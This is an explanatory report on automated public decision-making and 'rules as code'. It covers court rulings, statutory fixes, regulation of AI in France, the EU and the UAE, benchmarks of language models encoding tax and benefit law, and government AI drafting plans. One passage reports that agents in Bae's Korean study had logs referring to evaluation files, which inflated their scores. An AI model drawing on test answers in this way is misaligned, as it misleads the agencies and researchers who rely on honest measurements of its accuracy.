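*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) shows how a person may be unable to rely on a letter produced by an automated system. The Australian tax office sent a taxpayer a letter agreeing to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, which it described as including interest. He paid on time, but the office then told him he still owed more than A$300,000 in interest. An officer had entered information into a computer template and had not checked the letter it produced.

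The taxpayer argued that the letter recorded a decision to cancel the interest. The Full Federal Court held, by two to one, that no decision had been made, because a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process, and the officer had never considered cancelling the interest. The letter therefore did not relieve the taxpayer of the interest. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision had to change as technology did, and that people should be able to rely on what an agency sends them.

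If a decision needs a human mind, as the majority reasoned, an agency could disown any letter that no official had thought about, and a person might struggle to challenge that letter in court. Some Australian statutes avoid this by treating a computer's decision as the responsible official's. Social security law does so, which is one reason the agencies could not disown the unlawful cancellations of jobseekers' payments.

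In *Rules as code and the rule of law*, Kennedy (2024) treats *Pintarich* as proof that conventional judicial review is inadequate for automated decisions. Kennedy proposes that agencies be more open about their systems, that lawyers and programmers write the code together in a form humans can follow, and that lawyers learn more about software. Kennedy also argues that courts should be able to look beyond one person's dispute and examine how the agency designed and developed the program. The Tennessee court came close to doing this, though it took a class action, hundreds of exhibits and more than four years.

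Supervising software through individual cases would be slow even if every judge followed Kennedy's advice. *The Inscrutable Code?* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards, 2025) argues that automated decision-making in the UK receives too little public scrutiny before and after deployment, including from Parliament and the courts.

### Changing the law to fit the program

A legislature can also remove a divergence by rewriting the statute to match what the agency has been doing, as Australia did with income apportionment.

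For many years, Australian social security law counted wages in the benefit fortnight in which a person earned them, but payslips often covered different dates. From at least 2003 until December 2020, officials spread the amount on each payslip evenly over the days it covered and assigned the daily amounts to benefit fortnights. This method was more precise than Robodebt's because it used real payslips and short periods, but in 2023 the Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that it was unlawful too.

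Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 in one week, loses her job and claims a benefit from the following Monday. Her payslip covers both weeks, so apportionment moves A$500 into her first benefit fortnight, although she earned nothing while on the benefit. Under the simplified rules used for the Robodebt example, she would lose A$175. Other people gained from apportionment. If a man who was on the benefit throughout earned A$600 in one fortnight, and apportionment split it equally between two, his benefit would fall by A$150 in total instead of A$225.

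In late 2025 the Australian Parliament passed a law that made the past use of apportionment valid and set up a scheme offering people with affected debts up to A$600. The practical case for this was strong. Correct calculations would have required payslips up to twenty years old, and would have shown that some people owed more than the government had billed them. An elected parliament also made this choice openly, which was not true of the original method.

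But the law took a good legal argument away from people who had one, and the payments do not depend on how much each person lost. It also sets a bad precedent. An agency that finds a mistake early has to pay for it, but the longer an agency applies a wrong rule and the more people the rule affects, the more expensive the error is to correct and the stronger the case for declaring that it was never an error.

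Publishing official code could make such laws more tempting. If thousands of businesses had built an official encoding into their payroll software, amending the statute to match a bug in the code might be much cheaper than asking them all to recalculate. The statute would still take precedence over the code in theory, even though legislators had changed its text to match the code.

### Does it matter who wrote the logic?

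Most of these disputes depended on what a program did to people. Some newer rules also depend on whether the program can change its own logic or whether humans wrote it.

In June 2018, France's Constitutional Council reviewed a law that let agencies make more decisions about individuals by algorithm alone, and upheld it with conditions. An agency must control the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to a person, in detail and in intelligible terms, how it worked in their case. An agency cannot base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise the rules it applies without the agency's control and validation.

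Recital 12 of the European Union's AI Act, part of the introductory text that courts use to interpret the Act, excludes systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". A traditional tax calculator therefore falls outside the Act. This exclusion matters because the Act classes AI systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk, which will bring duties to test them, keep records and provide human oversight.

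The United Arab Emirates, which is also using AI to help draft its laws, issued a decree-law in December 2026 that limits AI's role according to the kind of power being exercised. Al Amir reports in *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities* that federal bodies may use AI to carry out their functions and make decisions without each statute having to be amended. AI may analyse a case and recommend an outcome, but may not exercise a discretionary power. The federal body remains responsible, and must tell people when AI played a substantive part in preparing a decision with legal consequences for them.

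It is unclear how these rules treat fixed code that an AI system wrote. Suppose a language model turns the Rates Rebate Act into forty lines of Python, an official approves them, and a council runs the same code on every application. In *Rules as Code and Large Language Models*, Soni and Kennedy contrast encodings, which deduce an answer from fixed rules, with language models, whose output depends on statistical likelihood. Once saved, the code belongs with the encodings, even though a language model wrote it.

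The code would probably satisfy the French condition, since it cannot change itself and an official validated it. The answer would be different if the agency let the model rewrite the code after each amendment and put the new version into use automatically, because the system as a whole would then be revising its own rules, even though each version was fixed while it ran.

Under the EU Act, the forty lines are much harder to classify. On a literal reading, they do not qualify for the exclusion, because people did not define the rules on their own. That does not automatically make them an AI system, because such a system must infer from its inputs how to produce an output, and subtracting and then multiplying is not inference in the ordinary sense. Yet recital 12 also treats the ability to derive an algorithm from inputs or data as a kind of inference, and a model that reads a statute and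 writes a program has arguably derived one.

The classification could depend on whether the code is correct. If the code matches the statute, Parliament arguably defined the rules and the model merely translated them, but if it diverges, no person defined the rule that the program applies. An agency would then have to find the code's errors to know whether the AI Act covered the program. It is better to ask, as the French council did, whether somebody with authority controls the rules and can explain them.

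The UAE's ban on AI discretion could miss cases where judgment is removed while the code is being written. If a language model writing the code replaced "undue hardship" with the poverty line, as the law students did, the program would only compare two numbers when a claim arrived, and no AI system would exercise any judgment at that point. The OECD's proposal addresses this by requiring discretionary elements to remain visible in the code instead of "being silently converted into deterministic rules".

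### Agency, caseworker, vendor, legislature

In Michigan and Tennessee, the courts treated the agency as answerable for the system. This is sensible because the agency chooses to use the program, holds the statutory power and can stop the harm. This approach also spares claimants from having to prove who made the mistake, which they are badly placed to do.

A caseworker may still have caused the error. In Tennessee, an employee checked the usual part of the system for a marker that would show that Patrick Guyton, a disabled man, qualified for Medicaid, but it was not there. According to the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee, the employee should have looked elsewhere, and TennCare also failed to consider information Guyton's mother had sent. The court held TennCare responsible for this as well. Blaming the employee would have achieved little, because the information was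 hidden in the system and the next employee might have made the same mistake.

Claimants have more difficulty holding vendors answerable than agencies. Gizmodo's *Judge Rules $400 Million Algorithmic System Illegally Denied Thousands of People's Medicaid* reports that Deloitte and other contractors built Tennessee's system for more than US$400 million, and Deloitte still maintains it. But the lawsuit named TennCare's director, not Deloitte, and the court found that a TennCare official, Kimberly Hagan, had the final say on the design and later updates. People who lose their cover have no contract with the company. The agency does, and could try to recover its costs, but it would have a weak claim if it had approved the faulty rule. It may also hesitate to sue the only firm that knows how to repair the software.

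*AI, the Rule of Law, and Algorithmic Rule by Law* calls the resulting shift in influence a "rule of coders". Civil servants have a duty to serve the public interest, but the people who design a system can shape thousands of decisions without owing that duty. The Tennessee findings only partly fit this description, because a public official could have overruled the coders, though only if she knew that they had made a choice.

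The legislature is responsible for a statute's wording, but a claimant can rarely sue it for drafting badly. Johnson won because the defect was in regulations made by ministers. If it had been in an Act of Parliament, an English court could not have struck the provision down as irrational, and she would probably have had to wait for Parliament to fix it.

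## How well do language models turn law into code and keep it current?

Programmers wrote the software in those court cases by hand, and encoding a statute that way is slow. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, cite anecdotal reports that an experienced coder manages four or five pages of law a day. At that rate, one person would need more than three years to encode the roughly 3,500 pages of the French tax code, and the law would change many times before they finished. A language model, an AI system that learns from text and can write prose and code on request, can draft a program from a page of law in minutes.

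On the available tests, the best models of late 2026 turn US tax forms into programs with few or no errors. Evidence about statutes is much scarcer, and models have done worst on law that has been amended several times.

### Running, matching and being right

A program translated from law may run without errors, or match a reference version usually written by an expert, and still give a claimant the wrong answer. Few studies test whether the program gives the right answers in real cases, because someone has to work out those answers without relying on the translation or the reference version.

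In *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs*, Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025) collected 591 provisions of French law on taxes, inheritance and social benefits, along with the Catala code that lawyers and computer scientists had written for each. They set aside 89 for testing and asked GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and some open models to encode them. Four of their five measures score how closely the output resembles the expert's code, and the fifth checks its syntax. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on training legal AI, reports that GPT-4.1 wrote valid syntax 88.8% of the time when given similar examples. That is consistent with 79 of the 89 provisions, a good result for a language with so little published code. But Lorenzo and colleagues did not run the programs on any cases, because the few existing tests covered whole programs rather than single provisions.

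One of their printed examples contains an error that such measures could easily miss. The expert's code applies a housing benefit rule from January 2023 until the end of September. Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model, wrote nearly the same lines but ended the period on 31 December, so its version could give the wrong answer to anyone who claimed in the last three months of the year.

Code can exactly match an expert's version and still be wrong, because experts make mistakes. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had models turn US tax forms into code, then compared 50 randomly chosen boxes from one model's version with the reference version. They proved that 43 gave the same results. The model was wrong in six of the other seven. In the seventh, the reference was wrong, using $400,000 for certain widowed taxpayers where the official instructions specify $200,000. Code with the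 same error would have run and matched the reference, but given those taxpayers the wrong figure.

A correct program can also score lower because it differs from the expert's. Australia's consumer code for telecommunications requires a phone company to explain how it prioritises complaints to any customer who is unhappy with the time limits or wants urgent treatment. In tests by Horner and colleagues, the expert encoded only the first condition, while some models encoded both. The scoring counted the extra rules as errors.

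Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, avoid the need for a reference by comparing the decisions that several encodings of one provision give in individual cases. Their method can find cases where two encodings disagree, which a lawyer can then decide, but it cannot detect a misreading that all the encodings share.

### Older models on benefits, complaints and permits

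Georgetown University's Beeck Center ran four experiments between June 2024 and February 2025 on seven states' rules for Medicaid and SNAP, the US food assistance programme. The experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, all long since superseded. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* summarises the results.

In the first experiment, all three models answered questions about who was eligible. They did better when each question covered only one condition, and none was clearly the best. In the second, GPT-4o summarised official policy documents. Its statements were generally accurate, but it often left out relevant rules or included irrelevant ones.

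In the third experiment, GPT-4o was asked to fill in a template of rules for each state. Without the policy documents, it got none of the income and asset limits right, but all of the citizenship and work requirements, which vary less between states. With the documents, it got the limits right more often. When it had no template, small changes in the prompt's wording changed the rules it produced.

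In the last experiment, the researchers asked GPT-4o for working software. A simple request produced unusable code, while detailed instructions produced code that ran and was partly correct. The researchers also tried working in stages, from a summary of the policy to pseudocode and then to code. The resulting program did not run, and they warned that errors at each stage could carry into the next.

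Horner and colleagues tested GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, models from 2024 and 2025, on the complaint-handling clauses of the Australian telecommunications code. The models had to write the clauses as rules in defeasible deontic logic, which represents obligations, permissions and prohibitions and lets one rule override another. An expert's version had 52 rules, and the best models reproduced 36 of them (69%) in full. One of these models, a version of GPT-4o with extra training on other clauses of the same code, wrote 45 rules in total. The models never confused an obligation with a permission. Most of their mistakes were in a rule's conditions, such as including too many or joining two with "and" where the text used "or".

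Graus (2026), in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, ran a more practical test using decision models from a Dutch government website where people can check whether they need a permit for work such as building a wind turbine. Experts wrote these models as decision tables based on the planning statute. Graus gave GPT-5.1 the legal text for 95 of them, one worked example and, in the most helpful versions of the test, a list of the questions each model should contain and the answers it could give. For 58 of the 95, Graus could run the official and generated models on the same 13,080 combinations of answers to the questions. They agreed on an average of 51% to 53% of the combinations.

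The generated model for reporting wind turbine noise closely resembled the official one, scoring 0.85 out of 1 for structure, but the two gave the same answer in only 30% of cases. The answers were yes or no, so random guessing would have matched about half the time. The model for alarm installations scored only 0.37 for structure because GPT-5.1 had left out some steps, but those steps never affected the result, so its answers matched the official model's in every case.

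These averages may understate what GPT-5.1 could do. Graus turned off its step-by-step reasoning, and the test gave unlikely combinations of answers the same weight as common ones. When Graus took the best of five attempts, 19 of the 58 models agreed with the official version in every case. But an agency encoding a new law would have no official version to compare the five attempts against, so it couldn't pick the best one this way.

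### Tax forms and the models of late 2026

Tax forms make a better test because accountants can fill in sample returns without looking at the code. Han and colleagues gave models the US federal tax forms and their official instructions, and asked them to write a short function for each box that requires a calculation. The complete program had more than 10,000 lines. The system ran it on sample returns from OpenTaxSolver, a free tax program, and the model rewrote any functions that gave the wrong result. The researchers then froze the code and tested it on returns that accountants had written for another benchmark. A return counted as correct only if every box was right.

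| Model | No program, with web search | First draft of program | After ordinary debugging | After box-by-box repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 66% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48% | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Kimi K3 | Not reported | 62.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Not reported | 27.5% | 75% | 75% |

These figures are for the 2025 tax year. They show a great improvement on the unusable code of 2024 and suggest that models do better when they write, test and run a program than when they work out each return directly. Box-by-box repair, the method Han and colleagues propose, did no better than ordinary debugging for any model in the table and was worse for three, but it raised the older GPT-5.5 from 17.5% to 95%.

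One mistake in a program can make many tax returns wrong. On the 2024 forms, GPT-5.5's repaired program got 91.4% of the boxes right but only 35.3% of the returns, mainly because it miscalculated the refund box, which made the return wrong for every taxpayer who was due a refund. An agency that looked only at the share of correct boxes could badly misjudge how many people the program would harm.

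The 100% score cannot rule out an error rate of one in twenty, because the test used so few returns. The article describes 51, but all the 2025 scores for programs are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests 40. The scores without a program are multiples of 2%, so the 66% and the 100% may come from different sets of returns. The test returns also used only about 73% of the branches in the code (the alternative paths it can take for different taxpayers), so mistakes in the other 27% could not have affected the score.

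Using forms also made the task easier, because tax officials had already done much of the legal interpretation when they wrote the instructions. Han and colleagues chose forms partly for that reason. An instruction to subtract line 14 from line 11 leaves little room for the disagreements that arise when people encode a statute. GPT-6's result is good evidence that a model can do much of the programming, but weak evidence that it can replace the lawyer who decides what the program should do.

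Claude Opus 5.5's first draft was right for 92.2% of the 2024 tax returns but only 52.5% of the 2025 ones, and GPT-6 fell from 100% to 95%. A new tax law had changed several rules for 2025, including the limit on deductions for state and local taxes. The models may have relied partly on what they had learned from older forms, but Han and colleagues did not test this, and the sets of returns may have differed.

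### Why an amendment is harder than a first translation

The US tax authority reissues its forms every year with the changes already included, whereas statutes usually change through separate amending laws, with instructions such as "replace 3,000 euros with 5,000 euros". *Consolidation* means applying these instructions to the statute to produce the text now in force. A coder then has to update the program. Besides the current text, which a first translation also requires, they need to know when the change takes effect, which existing cases it doesn't affect, and which other provisions depend on the altered words.

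The date a law takes effect is easy to get wrong. The US government announces each year's tax amounts the previous autumn, so someone who files a 2022 return in April 2023 using the newest announcement will apply the 2023 amounts. Bae found that this method picked the wrong document in all eleven years tested. Bae also calculated tax on 2,000 invented returns using the previous year's law, and the result was off by at least 1% for half of them.

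A new rule may also be in force before it applies to anyone. Korea raised its revenue limits for small and medium enterprises (SMEs) in September 2025. Bae found 44 listed companies with revenue between the old and new limits, and none had changed status in its next annual report. Another article of the law fixes a company's status for a year at a time, based on earlier accounts. A program that applied the new limits immediately would probably have misclassified all 44.

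Transitional clauses, such as the Korean one that protected existing SMEs until March 2018, can keep an old rule in force for some people and not others. Korea's official website keeps every past transitional clause at the end of the current text, including those that expired years ago. A model has to identify which clauses are still in force, and judges can disagree about that. South Korea's Supreme Court held that an old clause in a tax statute remained in force after the statute was completely rewritten, but the Constitutional Court later ruled that this interpretation was unconstitutional.

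Models may also apply the wrong version of the law. Bae cites a study of 51,956 Chinese civil judgments in which nine language models were strongly biased towards the newer law. Using the newer law is a sensible default for questions about the present, but it can produce the wrong answer about a contract or benefit from before the law changed.

When provisions refer to one another, amending one can change how others apply, even if the amendment doesn't mention them. Under the Australian code, a phone company can close a complaint if the customer agrees or if it has complied with one of three other clauses. The language models wrote conditions such as "has complied with clause (c)" but did not connect them to their own encoding of clause (c). If an amendment changed what clause (c) required, a coder could update that clause correctly and the rule on closing complaints would still not reflect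 the change. In the Dutch study, the models that determine whether someone needs a permit resembled the official versions much less when the legal text had nine or more cross-references (0.37) than when it had four or fewer (0.60).

### Consolidating German statutes

People make mistakes with amended law too. In October 2019 a German court banned evening and Sunday afternoon matches at SC Freiburg's new football stadium, relying on noise limits that a revised regulation had relaxed by five decibels two years earlier. Prior, Hof and colleagues (2025), in *Risks and Limits of Automatic Consolidation of Statutes*, use this case to explain why Germany needs reliable consolidated texts. The government's free website can be more than a year behind and does not offer earlier versions.

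In one test, GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, was asked to apply 908 amendments to sections of the civil, criminal, commercial and income tax codes. Its output matched the official text exactly, apart from spacing and invisible characters, for 50.3% of the amendments. The rate was 75.9% for the criminal code and 30.2% for the income tax code.

The model did worse when it had to apply several amendments in a row. For example, one amendment might add a sentence about damage above €10,000, and a later one might change that sentence. If the model inserts the sentence wrongly, the later amendment has nothing to change. Prior and colleagues tested 117 such sequences, with an average of 2.8 amendments each. The model got 20.5% of them exactly right, including only one of the 43 income tax sequences.

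Most of this did not show up in similarity scores. One measure, which compares the meaning of two texts, averaged about 97% for both single amendments and sequences of them. Such scores stay high because an amendment usually changes only a few words of a section. They also treat near-synonyms as similar even when the law gives them different meanings.

A legal expert reviewed 100 of the imperfect texts as if they were law. In 36 the error made a material change within the section, and in 12 the change was major or affected people's rights. Most of the rest were technical or cosmetic. If that sample is typical, roughly a quarter of all the amendments produced a text with a materially different meaning. The expert thought 78 of the 100 would be easy to correct once someone found the error.

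These results should be treated as historical, and the model did not cause all the failures. The text of the amendments was extracted from multi-column PDFs, and extraction errors made the income tax results look especially bad. But the test left out five documents with retroactive amendments, and including them might have lowered the score.

Simpler software has done better with cleaner data. Prior and colleagues describe a 2008 Japanese system that used sixteen text patterns on well-structured documents and was 99.47% accurate, while a Greek system working from inconsistent PDFs began at 37.1%. *Towards an Automatic Consolidation of French Law* (2023) reports that a tool automated 93% of the operations previously done by hand, and that some of the rest were ambiguous even to a human. *Algorithm for Automatic Legislative Text Consolidation* (Etcheverry, 2025) reports that a generative model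 in France succeeded with more than 63% of a difficult bill. The four scores measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods, but they suggest that a government could make consolidation much easier by publishing amendments in a structured format.

Today's models would probably do much better than GPT-4.1-mini on the German test, but nobody seems to have repeated it with them. Accuracy needs to be very high because errors accumulate. If a model applied each amendment correctly 99% of the time and nobody checked its work, about 40% of sections would contain a mistake after being amended 50 times (1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39).

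### Korean rules against company records

Bae's November 2026 study tested newer models on law that had changed. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B each wrote Python functions to decide whether a Korean company was an SME in a given year. Bae varied how much of the law each model received. Each function then got two scores, one for matching Bae's own program and one for matching the companies' annual reports. These are the average results for Gemini, the main model in the study:

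| Legal text supplied | Match with Bae's program | Match with company reports | Match with reports, firms under the transitional clause, 2015–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 86.6% | 80.1% |
| Current law | 94.5% | 86.3% | 80.5% |
| Main provisions in force at the time | 96.8% | 88.4% | 77.7% |
| Wider selection, including the transitional clause | 98.9% | 89.0% | 81.7% |

With the wider selection, Gemini's functions reproduced Bae's program almost perfectly but disagreed with the companies' own reports in 11% of cases. The 11% can't be read as the model's error rate, because companies can misjudge their own status and Bae's data lacked some of the facts the law requires. The gap still shows how much a score can depend on whose answers the functions are checked against. Using the wider selection instead of the main provisions raised the match with Bae's program by 2.1 percentage points,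 but raised the match with company reports by only 0.6. Bae notes that the second gain was bound to be somewhat smaller, because a function that copies the program more faithfully also copies its mistakes.

Gemini did surprisingly well without any legal text, for two reasons. Two-thirds of the company reports stated SME status, and only about 12% involved revenue close enough to the limit to make the size test difficult. The model had also memorised some of the law. In a comparison on US income tax for 2013–22, its functions matched an established calculator to within a dollar 97% of the time without any legal text, whereas GPT-4o failed on every income limit in 2024. However, a model cannot have memorised amendments passed after its training ended.

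The overall averages also hide how much the transitional clause mattered for the companies it protected. For those companies' 2015 reports, Claude Opus 5.5's functions agreed with the companies 93.5% of the time when the model had the clause and 34.8% of the time when it did not. Most of the law was the same in both versions of the test, but leaving out this one clause made the program wrong about most of these companies.

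One of Gemini's functions got the right answer for the wrong reason. It had only the current law, without the transitional clause, so it gave the protected companies a three-year grace period from another part of the Act. This produced the correct status in the reports up to 2017 but could produce the wrong one afterwards, so a test that stopped in 2017 would have missed the error.

In a comparison planned in advance, Bae found that neither the main provisions nor a wider selection of law worked consistently better across the four models. The wider selection helped Claude Opus and Haiku in some years but made no clear difference for Gemini.

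Bae had to discard the study's first round of tests because 33 of its 78 logs mentioned files used in the evaluation. When given no legal text, Gemini named the correct revenue limit every time in that round, but 60% of the time after Bae isolated it from those files. An agency could be misled just as badly if it tests a model on cases the model can look up or may have seen in training.

Some legal changes cannot be put into code. German hospitals must perform a minimum number of certain operations each year, but one that falls short may keep its permission to perform them unless insurers have "justified substantial doubts" about its forecast that it will meet the minimum. The share of hospital sites below the minimum that kept permission rose from 34% for 2021 to 64% for 2022, after the rules began to accept the pandemic as an excuse. Updating the minimum in a program would not have captured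 this change.

None of these studies tested ordinary maintenance, in which a coder updates a working program to reflect an amending law and leaves the rest unchanged. Han and colleagues came closest by having models debug their own code, which apparently broke some code that had worked. On the 2024 forms, GPT-6's score fell from 100% for its first draft to 86.3% after ordinary debugging, and Claude Opus 5.5's fell from 92.2% to 76.5%.

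New Zealand's rates rebate would make a good small test of whether a model can keep legal code current. The model would receive the program from before July 2025 and the amendment that created a higher threshold for people with a SuperGold Card. The updated program would have to give cardholders the higher threshold from that date, keep the extra $500 for each dependant, and return the same answer for every earlier claim.

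## Where does AI already draft or revise rules?

Several governments have started using AI on their own rules or have announced that they will. The announcements often mix four jobs that carry different risks. In the case of New Zealand's rates rebate, an AI system could propose the higher threshold for SuperGold cardholders after finding that couples on the state pension could not get the full rebate. It could also draft the section that created the threshold, convert that section into a program, or check one couple's claim against it.

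Mistakes in some of these jobs are much easier to correct than in others. If AI misjudges a claim, a tribunal can compare the decision with the Act. A bad conversion may affect every claimant, but they can still point to the authoritative text. Once Parliament enacts a drafting mistake, however, the mistake is part of that text. If a model wrote $44,600 where the policy staff wanted $46,400, the lower threshold would probably apply to cardholders until Parliament amended the Act again, because courts correct only obvious slips and $44,600 looks plausible.

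| Programme | Job | Who makes the final decision | What exists so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porto Alegre, Brazil, 2023 | Drafting | City council | One ordinance in force |
| US Department of Transportation | Drafting, sorting public comments | Department officials | One draft rule, according to a staff member |
| United Arab Emirates | Drafting, proposing amendments | Ministers and officials | An office and a white paper |
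| Virginia, US | Proposing cuts and simpler wording | State agencies | A governor's order |
| Abu Dhabi | Converting rules, checking cases | Officials | A working pilot for food imports |

### Drafting new text

The clearest example of an AI-drafted law is a minor ordinance in Porto Alegre. In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor, asked ChatGPT to write an ordinance that would stop the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. He submitted the result unchanged, and the other councillors passed it unanimously before learning that ChatGPT had written it. An elected council still made the decision, and a short ordinance about water meters carries little risk. But legislators elsewhere may have done the same without disclosing it, so the known cases are probably an undercount.

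The US Department of Transportation has planned to use AI to draft or revise its regulations, which cover dangerous subjects such as aircraft, gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals. ProPublica reported the plan in January 2026, using department records and interviews with six staff members.

More than 100 employees had attended a demonstration the month before. One recalled the presenter claiming that Google's Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. The presenter took a topic from the audience and typed in keywords, and Gemini produced something resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency tells the public what it intends to change. According to one staff member, it appeared to be missing the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, the part that people must obey.

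Much of a typical notice is a preamble that explains the agency's reasons, so a model could write most of the pages without writing any of the law. US courts judge a regulation by the reasons the agency gave for it and can strike it down if those reasons are poor, yet the presenter reportedly described most of what goes into preambles as "word salad". If an official settles on a rule and then asks Gemini to justify it, the preamble may contain reasons that nobody at the department had. The Australian tax office had a smaller version of this problem when its computer template produced a letter recording a decision that no officer had made.

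Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told colleagues in January that it shouldn't take more than 20 minutes to get a draft rule out of Gemini. He wanted to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for the White House office that reviews regulations, in 30 days. Twenty minutes is about 0.2% of the working hours in a month, so whether the target is realistic depends almost entirely on how quickly people can do everything else, including the engineering and economic analysis behind the rule.

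ProPublica reported that the department had used AI to draft one Federal Aviation Administration rule under the plan but had not yet published it. Its source was a staff member who had been briefed on the rule. It is unclear how much of the wording came from Gemini or how heavily people revised it.

Staff who opposed the plan argued that writing a rule requires knowledge of the subject and of existing statutes, regulations and case law, and that an oversight could lead to deaths. The presenter seemed untroubled that language models sometimes produce false statements, because employees would catch them. One employee concluded that their job would be to proofread the machine's work. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared using Gemini to having a high-school intern write the rules. Skerry, of the consumer group Public Citizen, raised similar safety concerns in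 *Trump's AI-ification of the Rulemaking Process*.

Outside researchers disagreed. Some thought Gemini could save time as a closely supervised research assistant. Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law, thought it made sense to try such tools, but with a lot of scepticism. Zerzan had called the department the "point of the spear", but two of the administration's technology officials were sceptical about the scale of the plan, and one called it "very much a marketing thing".

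By August 2026 the department also planned to use AI agents at a later stage, to sort public comments by category and sentiment, according to Lee's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a similar tool to classify each commenter as supporting a proposal, opposing it or neutral.

Sorting public comments by sentiment could save agencies a lot of reading, but sentiment is a poor guide to what a comment contains. Suppose a pipeline engineer praises a proposed rule but warns that the pressure limit in one paragraph would burst older pipes. A tool that files the comment under "support" has classified it correctly but lost the warning, and the agency must respond to significant objections like this one before it issues the final rule.

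A department that used both tools could publish a proposal that one AI system wrote and rely on another to summarise the public response. No rule is known to have gone through both steps. But Justin Ubert, a cybersecurity official at the department's transit agency, predicted at a conference in January that humans would eventually just monitor "AI-to-AI interactions".

Former federal officials told Lee that courts might overturn rules made with AI, because agencies must show reasoned decision-making and people cannot understand most AI systems well enough to explain their conclusions. Such a rule could still survive, since courts mostly examine the written record rather than how the drafter thought. It may be safe if an official checks the model's reasons and really adopts them, but it is vulnerable if the official cannot explain why the model dismissed an objection.

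### The UAE's plan for a self-updating legal system

The United Arab Emirates wants AI to suggest which laws need changing and to help write them. It announced the plan in April 2025, and its Cabinet set up a Regulatory Intelligence Office to run it. According to Dubai Eye's *UAE Cabinet approves AI powered legislative system*, the system would combine federal and local laws, court rulings, official procedures and public services in a single database. It would also follow legal developments abroad, look for gaps in UAE law and suggest updates.

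Such a database could help officials find rules that have become impossible to obey. Suppose a licensing rule requires a certificate that another department stopped issuing two years ago. Applicants discover the problem one at a time, and neither department may realise it exists. Software that compares the rule with current procedures could have flagged the conflict on the day the certificate was discontinued. An official would then have needed only to confirm it and decide which department should make a change.

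*UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* (Akin Gump, 2025) reports that Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, promised that the system would make lawmaking "faster and more precise". The plan's best-known figure, a cut of up to 70% in the time it takes to make a law, is a target the government set at launch, so it isn't evidence that the system works.

The closest measured figure is much lower. OpenAI and a project funded by the US Department of Energy had 19 experts assess AI agents on drafting tasks from environmental reviews by 18 federal agencies. The experts found that the agents could cut drafting time by up to roughly 15%. Environmental reviews are not laws, and newer models may save more time, but OpenAI sells these models, so it had no reason to understate the time saved.

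Faster drafting could not by itself cut the time needed to make a law by 70% unless drafting took up most of the process. Suppose a law takes 20 months, and drafters spend four of them writing it. Cutting drafting time by 15% saves about 18 days. Even if a model wrote the text instantly, the law would still take 16 months, a saving of 20%. To reach six months, the government would also have to shorten research, consultation, review and approval, and people affected by the law can object to it during some of those stages.

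In a white paper launched at Davos in January 2026, the UAE Government (2026) says the plan includes a "digital twin", a live model of all the country's regulation. The twin would monitor changes, propose amendments and simulate their effects on the economy and society. It would also connect to public services, enforcement and the courts. A single system would therefore be involved in at least three of the four jobs, and a mistake in one job could affect the others.

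According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, officials would measure a new law's results against defined metrics and could respond with guidance or small changes to the legislation. The choice of metric would strongly affect which changes are proposed. For example, the UAE bans most outdoor work in the sun around midday in summer. A system that tracked construction output might propose a shorter break, while one that tracked heatstroke might propose a longer one. Either proposal would look like a neutral reading of the data, even though choosing what to measure was a political decision.

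The white paper describes AI as an assistant to legislators and keeps humans as the decision-makers "at every critical point". It also ranks coherent and clear legislation above faster lawmaking, which is in tension with the 70% target. The December 2026 decree-law on AI in federal bodies goes further by legally requiring human review of AI-generated decisions, according to The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026). Neither document settles which points are critical. An official who approves the final text of an amendment makes a decision, but the system may already have selected which of many possible amendments the official sees.

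The government wrote the white paper with Presight, an AI company in the Emirati technology group G42, and the consultancy PwC. PwC is also helping to design the system, so it was partly describing its own work. The government's account of the launch doesn't name any law the system has drafted or amended. Until the office identifies one and publishes the model's draft beside the enacted version, outsiders can't judge how good the drafting is or how much of it lawyers had to redo.

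### Searching old rules for things to cut

Some US states have tried AI for the more modest task of reviewing existing regulations. Ohio used an AI search tool to find outdated and duplicated rules. In July 2025 Glenn Youngkin, then governor of Virginia, ordered a review in which AI would scan the state's regulations for conflicts with statute, redundant requirements and needlessly complicated wording. An agency that accepts such a tool's suggestion must still amend or repeal the regulation through the ordinary process.

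When a model suggests improvements to legislation, too many suggestions are safer than too few, provided people have time to read them. If 60 out of 100 suggestions are useless, a lawyer can discard them and the state still gains 40 improvements. Jersey's drafting office benefited in this way when an AI tool for identifying offences exposed bad habits in how drafters had written them.

Labeling a rule "redundant" is risky because this is often a legal judgment that can be mistaken for a factual finding. Two rules that seem to require the same safety inspection may cover different buildings, or one may apply only because the other has an exception. Where statutes define "child" in dozens of ways, a tool that misses such differences could remove many definitions as duplicates.

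In 2025, a leaked presentation from the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, proposed using AI to eliminate half of all federal regulations. AI would also draft the documents for lawyers to edit. The housing department has tried this approach on its own rules. A target of half puts pressure on reviewers, because anyone who rejects a proposed deletion has to find another rule to delete, whether or not half the rules are unnecessary.

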